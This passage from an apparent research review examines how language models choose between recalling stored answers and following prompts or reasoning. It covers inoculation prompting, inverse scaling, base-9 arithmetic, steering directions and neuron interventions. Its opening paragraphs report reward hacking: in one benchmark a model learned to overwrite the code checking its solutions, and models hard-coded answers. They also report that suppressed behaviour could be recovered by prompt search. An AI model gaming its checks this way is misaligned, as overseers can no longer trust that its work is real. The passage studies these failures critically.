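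Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from triggering hard-coding by replacing the English request for it with a new token that users can't type, and removing the token before release. When a user typed the English request, hard-coding fell to 29.7% for Qwen and 10.4% for OLMo, but only to 73.7% for Gemma. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. In tests on harmful advice, an automated prompt search with access to the weights brought back much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo.

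They also tested a method that, much like the sinks, trains separate parameters on the flagged examples and then deletes them. It cut Gemma's hard-coding on request to 2.4%, but Gemma then wrote correct code only 32.3% of the time, about half the rate after stratified inoculation.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that after plain inoculation, models showed the unwanted behaviour even under unrelated prompts and learned less of the desired behaviour. Their stratified version reduced both problems in tests on six combinations of model and traits. Only 5% of the original training examples were clean, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training positions and gave them varied prompts. The clean examples must be chosen carefully, because bad examples among them made the unwanted behaviour much more common, although mistakenly putting clean examples under the request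 did little harm.

Protection may also fade with more training. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs of this in the coding and insult tasks, and their coding runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps.

The problem is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training answers and can discover shortcuts that nobody put in the data. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent this, Qwen3-4B learned within 80 to 100 steps to overwrite the code that checked its solutions. Without a countermeasure, it did so in 79% of test answers. Inoculation prompting, which asks for such tricks during training, might also lead the model to try them more often. Africa and Holmes cite Wong and colleagues' 2026 finding that it protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They report that Anthropic nevertheless used it in high-risk training settings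 for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

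## Can a finished model be told to recall or to reason?

Wichers and colleagues put their instructions into the training prompts. A user of a finished model can only write an instruction into the prompt, and the model may follow what it has stored instead. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected tasks on which such instructions often failed. They ran a public contest for tasks on which language models trained with more computation did worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries.

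One winner, Memo Trap, has 936 prompts that each call for a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. For example, the model might have to write a sentence that begins "A stitch in time saves" and ends with "seven". People who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the intended answer every time, but larger models tended to choose the familiar ending. In a related task, the model has to copy a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and in one example GPT-4 corrected the mistake. Another task redefines π as 462.

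McKenzie and colleagues explain these failures as a conflict between the information in the prompt and the information in the weights. A model trained with more computation has memorised the quotation more strongly, which makes it harder for the instruction to override. But most of the models they tested had only been pretrained. Such a model continues an instruction as it would any other text, and in ordinary text "A stitch in time saves" is nearly always followed by "nine".

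*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the downward trend reversed in still larger models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, every task showed either this recovery or a flat trend. A flat trend means only that larger models did no worse than smaller ones, so a model could still be ignoring the instruction much of the time.

### Addition in base 9

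A model that follows the request can easily choose an unusual last word, but to apply an unusual rule it must also be able to carry the rule out. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a carried 1 stands for nine. To add 27 and 36, one adds 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is nine plus four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 64, whereas in base 10 it would be 63.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases and told them which base to use. They also checked whether the models had understood the instruction, by asking for the next number after a given one. These are the results for GPT-4, in the version of March 2023:

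| Base | Next number right | Sums right, plain request | Sums right, "think step by step" | Step by step, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of its failure to add in that base. It added much better in base 8 and base 16, which are common in computing, even though base 9 is closer to ordinary base 10. This is what we would expect if its skill in a base depends on how many examples of that base were in its training text.

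Differences in difficulty between the bases seem too small to explain the drop from 100% to 23.4%. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. The last column shows that 16 worked examples raised the base 9 score from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing any weights. GPT-4 could evidently add in base 9 much of the time, but naming the base wasn't enough to make it do so.

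In another of the eleven tasks, Wu and colleagues told the models that knights and bishops had swapped starting squares in chess. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it named the new squares correctly every time, but it judged whether an opening was legal with only 53.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% under the normal rules and 50% for guessing. The drop was smaller on logic problems whose premises contradict common sense, from 98.8% on the ordinary versions to 82.7%. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, so Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum.

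But a low score doesn't show why a model failed. A model that answers 63 to the sum above has probably fallen back on ordinary addition, while one that answers 65 has probably made a slip in base 9. *MatheMagic* counted the first kind of error separately and found it even in the strongest models it tested in 2025, so stating a rule still didn't always override a stored habit. Its problems differ from the base 9 sums, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much models improved between 2023 and 2025.

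### A control for context or memory

If a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital, a model could sensibly answer either London or Paris. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained models to give either answer on request. One instruction was to answer only from the context, meaning the text supplied with the question, and the other was to ignore the context. A question counted as solved only if the model answered London under the first instruction and Paris under the second, so a model that always followed the context would score zero.

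After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 95% of new questions. To find where the model represents the choice of source, the researchers ran it on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the output of selected attention layers at the last token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the answer from the context became probable only after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers then retrieve the answer from it.

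Next, the researchers searched the activity after layer 16 for a single direction, u, that carries this choice. They adjusted u until swapping only the part of the activity that lies along it switched the answer as reliably as possible. To steer the model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set that part by hand:

new activity = activity − (u · activity) u + c u,

where u has length 1, and u · activity is the amount of activity along it. The first two terms leave everything except that amount, and the last puts in the chosen value. The researchers used c = 6 for the context and c = −6 for stored knowledge.

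With steering, the model solved 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with written instructions. Steering along the same direction also worked in versions of Llama that had never been fine-tuned on the task. The original instruction-trained model solved 73% this way, far more than with instructions. The base model, which had only been pretrained, solved none when steered without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. Steering had much less effect on a separately fine-tuned base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

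The Llama versions that did better on the task also had values along u that differed more between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. Gemma 2 and Mistral each had a comparable direction of their own.

This is good causal evidence because every question has two known answers and the intervention switches between them. But the intervention controls where the answer comes from, which only partly matches the difference between recalling and reasoning. Paris comes from memory, but the model can copy London from the prompt without reasoning.

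Some of the arithmetic questions come closer. If the prompt says that 5 = 9, the model has to calculate (5 + 1) ÷ 2 using 9 in place of 5, which gives 5 instead of 3. Steering partly carried over to the arithmetic set, but both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the context gave the final answer than when it changed only one part of the problem.

### Planted answers

Huang, Fu and colleagues tried to switch language models directly between memorising and generalising (*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2024, revised 2025). They built two tasks in which the two behaviours produce different answers.

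In the context task, a prompt might state that Rose is an eagle, that Rose is crimson and that Vicky is an eagle, among several irrelevant facts, and then ask for Vicky's colour. The model should infer crimson, since Vicky is the same animal as Rose. But in training Vicky might always have been red, so "red" would be the memorised answer. (The main description gives each name one fixed colour, whereas the list of settings gives it five.)

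In the arithmetic task, the model adds four numbers. When the third and fourth numbers are one of ten particular pairs, such as 91 and 497, the model was trained to give a meaningless code instead of the sum. On a new problem such as 21 + 285 + 91 + 497, the general answer is 894 and the memorised answer is the code.

The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. They then chose the neurons to change as follows:

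1. They reordered the statements in a prompt, or swapped the first two numbers. They kept pairs of prompts where the model gave the memorised answer to one version and the general answer to the other.
2. For each neuron, they computed the average difference in activity between the two behaviours.
3. They ranked the neurons by how strongly their activity correlated with the behaviour, and selected those at the top.
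4. While the model ran, they shifted each selected neuron towards the desired behaviour, by an amount proportional to its average difference.

For example, if a neuron's activity averages 0.8 when the model generalises and 0.5 when it memorises, the difference is 0.3. With a strength setting of 2, the intervention adds 0.6 to make the model generalise and subtracts 0.6 to make it memorise. The researchers searched for the best strength and share of neurons to adjust for each task.

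| Model and task | Memorising switched to generalising | Neither answer | Generalising switched to memorising | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, context | 83.7% | 12.3% | 35.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 70.3% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.2, context | 65.9% | 14.6% | 50.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.2, arithmetic | 92.3% | 7.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make a model generalise than memorise, but only the context task with GPT-2 shows this clearly. The Llama figures seem to come from very few cases. The percentages for switching Llama's memorised arithmetic answers to generalised ones are multiples of one thirteenth, both in this test and in a later test of transfer between tasks, which suggests 12 successes in 13 attempts in this test. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. The figures for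 switching generalised answers to memorised ones fit 36 successes in 54 attempts.

The high share of answers in the "neither" columns may explain part of the asymmetry. An imprecise push towards memorising can suppress the general answer without making the model give the particular colour or code it stored.

The set-up also made the models unusually easy to switch between memorising and generalising. The researchers stopped training when each model was giving a mixture of both kinds of answer. On the context task, they stopped when 28% of answers were memorised and 55% were general. Reordering a few statements was then sometimes enough to switch the behaviour, and the researchers used those cases to choose the neurons. The same intervention might not work on a model that has firmly memorised an answer.

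The training also planted the memorised answers, and the codes are an odd kind of memory. Training combined each special pair of numbers with random first and second numbers, so the model learned to give the code regardless of the first and second numbers. It had learned an exception to the rule for addition, and that exception applies to new problems, unlike a list of stored sums. Memories from pretraining may be harder to isolate. When Yan and colleagues weakened neurons linked to leaked maths answers in Qwen, the model still gave most of the answers.

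### Do the same neurons work elsewhere?

Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons' effect depended on one training run. They fine-tuned Llama again with a different seed and shifted the neurons they had selected in the first run. On the context task, 62.5% of memorised answers became general and 54.8% of general answers became memorised. On arithmetic, the figures were 77.1% and 57.4%. The neurons therefore mattered in both runs, which makes sense because both used the same frozen Llama weights.

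As a control, the researchers shifted the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and the model never gave either answer. But each random shift could be as large as the largest one in the real intervention, in either direction, so the control was probably much more disruptive. It shows only that large random shifts break the model. A fairer control would shift random neurons by the original amounts, since even a small disturbance might switch some answers in a model so close to the boundary.

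Transfer between tasks was uneven. On the context task, neurons chosen on arithmetic switched 65.9% of memorised answers to general ones, as many as that task's own neurons did, but only 22.8% of general answers to memorised ones. Neurons chosen on the context task switched 15.4% and 9.3% on arithmetic, respectively. If Llama had one switch between memorising and generalising for all tasks, neurons chosen on either task should have worked on both.

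### One direction for reasoning?

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found something closer to a general switch. They gathered one set of questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and another that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. They recorded the model's activity at the last token of each question and computed a direction for each layer:

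r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions.

This is the *difference-in-means* method. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2) in a model with only two activity values, r would be (2, −1). To steer the model, the researchers chose one layer and changed its activity at every token of the question:

new activity = activity + α × r.

A positive α moves the activity towards that of a typical reasoning question, and a negative α moves it towards that of a typical memory question. In the small example, setting α = 0.1 adds (0.2, −0.1) to the activity.

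They did this for four model families and tuned α on separate validation questions. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam, which they divided into a reasoning part and a memory part. MGSM contains school maths problems in several languages, and PopQA contains factual questions. The table gives the base models' accuracy, in per cent, before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro, memory part | PopQA |
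|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Scores never fell, but the gains were uneven. Llama and Gemma improved a lot on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, but Mistral hardly changed there and gained nothing on MGSM. On GSM8K, three of the four models gained between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is about one standard error of a single score even on the full test.

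Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. OLMo 2 7B solved 11.5% of GSM8K here but 67.5% when Merullo and colleagues tested it, so the prompts or the way of reading the answers must have differed a good deal. A model that scores so far below its ability can gain from anything that makes it attempt the question properly or finish in the expected format. Tuning alone can find a change that helps, so a useful comparison would be a random direction with its own carefully tuned α.

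### What the direction separates

Hong and colleagues sorted the questions by type, without checking how the model solved them. They had GPT-4o rate each MMLU-Pro question from 0 for recall to 1 for reasoning, and split the questions at 0.5. They put all of GSM8K and MGSM in the reasoning set, and all of PopQA and a collection of Chinese humanities questions in the memory set.

A model can answer a reasoning question from memory. Qwen2.5, for example, had probably stored the answer to the MATH-500 problem about 2²⁴. This study would have classed that problem as a reasoning question whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. The direction therefore certainly separates two kinds of question, but other evidence is needed to show whether it also separates two ways of answering the same question.

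The questions' positions along the direction agree well with GPT-4o's ratings (rank correlation 0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral). Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, lie near the middle. Both results are consistent with the direction representing how much recall and reasoning a question needs, but they don't show how the model then answers it.

The steering also depended on the labels, since the researchers used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. A user or a program would have to sort each question before choosing the sign. The gains on both types of question suggest that a stronger signal about the type can help a model answer, which is useful but is not the same as telling the model to reason instead of recall.

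Hong and colleagues also examined cases where Llama's activity didn't match GPT-4o's label. One question was how fast a sound wave travels in air if its frequency is four times as high. GPT-4o had labelled this a memory question, but Llama's activity lay on the reasoning side, and its reasoning led to an answer of a quarter of the original speed. When they pushed the activity towards the memory side, Llama correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on the frequency.

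They collected 184 such questions that Llama had answered wrongly, and steering raised its accuracy on them from 0 to 21%. Because Llama had failed all of these questions, its accuracy could not fall. Any disturbance that changes the answers will make some of them right by luck, and choosing again at random from the ten options would get about one in ten right. To measure the real benefit, the researchers would also have to steer Llama on questions with the same mismatch that it had answered correctly, and count how many it then got wrong.

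### Problems with new numbers

GSM-Symbolic gives better evidence about how the models reached their answers. It contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details, so remembering the original answer doesn't help. Hong and colleagues found that pushing the four models towards reasoning raised their accuracy on both sets of problems. Pushing them towards memory lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push even raised the GSM8K score a little. They infer that the models had been trained on GSM8K problems and could partly answer from memory.

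That pattern fits the direction affecting reasoning more than recall, but the evidence is indirect. The collections may differ in difficulty, and any disturbance could lower accuracy more on harder problems. The small rise on GSM8K may be due to chance. A closer comparison would use only the 100 original problems and their own variants, and count how often a push towards memory made the model answer a variant with the original problem's answer. If a model that correctly answered 8 for 2³⁶ answered 7 after the push, which is the answer for 2²⁴, the push would have switched it from working out the answer to recalling one.

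All four models are small by current standards, and the tests covered short answers. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the direction matters when a model works through a problem at length. Such a model can recall a fact in one sentence and calculate with it in the next, so applying the same push throughout the answer may be too crude.

### Word counts and a moving direction

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B to test two assumptions behind this work. The first is that a single direction is enough to separate reasoning questions from factual ones. Nabi drew 200 reasoning questions from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 factual ones from PopQA and TriviaQA.

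In an earlier selection of maths problems and factual questions, length alone sorted the two groups with about 96.5% accuracy because the maths problems were much longer. Nabi therefore matched the groups for length, which reduced that figure to 64.75%. A single direction in the model's activity then sorted the questions with 99.75% accuracy, as accurately as a classifier that used all 1,024 activity values. But a classifier that used only word counts, weighted by how distinctive each word was, reached 96% without any access to the model. Most of what the direction picked out could therefore be the difference in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia, rather than whether the model was reasoning.

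The 96% applies to Nabi's questions, not to those of Hong and colleagues, who covered more subjects and languages. They found that one direction separated Chinese humanities questions and English factual ones from maths problems. Questions from subjects as different as physics and history also fell on the same side if both called for reasoning. This is hard to explain by vocabulary alone, though differences in wording could still explain part of the separation. A stricter test would compare questions that have the same subject and vocabulary but differ in whether the answer needs working out.

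The second assumption is that the direction stays the same when a developer trains the model further. Nabi computed the direction separately in the original model and in a public version trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine of the angle between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, which corresponds to about 63°, and was 0.173 in the layer that changed most. The new direction still sorted the questions as well as the old one had, with 99.5% accuracy.

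So the later model still distinguished the two kinds of question but represented the difference in another way. Anyone steering with such a direction would be wise to recompute it after each round of training. This also matters for DiRL, a method by Xia and colleagues that computes the direction once and uses it as a fixed guide during reinforcement learning. Nabi did not run DiRL, and a fixed guide could still help early in training even if it later stops matching the model's representation.

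The shift should be interpreted with care, because more than one direction can sort questions perfectly. Nabi also found a direction in the original model by training a classifier, and it sorted the questions just as well as the difference in means. Yet the cosine between these two directions was as low as about 0.73 in the middle layers. The change after reinforcement learning was considerably larger than that, but part of it may reflect a general rearrangement of the model's activity, since the activity on identical questions had also changed, most of all in the last layer.

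Nabi's study is small, with one model, 400 questions and a single later checkpoint that someone else had trained. Nabi didn't test steering, so the study can't show whether steering along the old direction would still have worked after reinforcement learning. The direction that Minder and colleagues found kept most of its effect in several versions of Llama. They selected it for how well it switched the model's answer, whereas Nabi computed a direction from the average difference between two sets of questions, as did Hong and colleagues.
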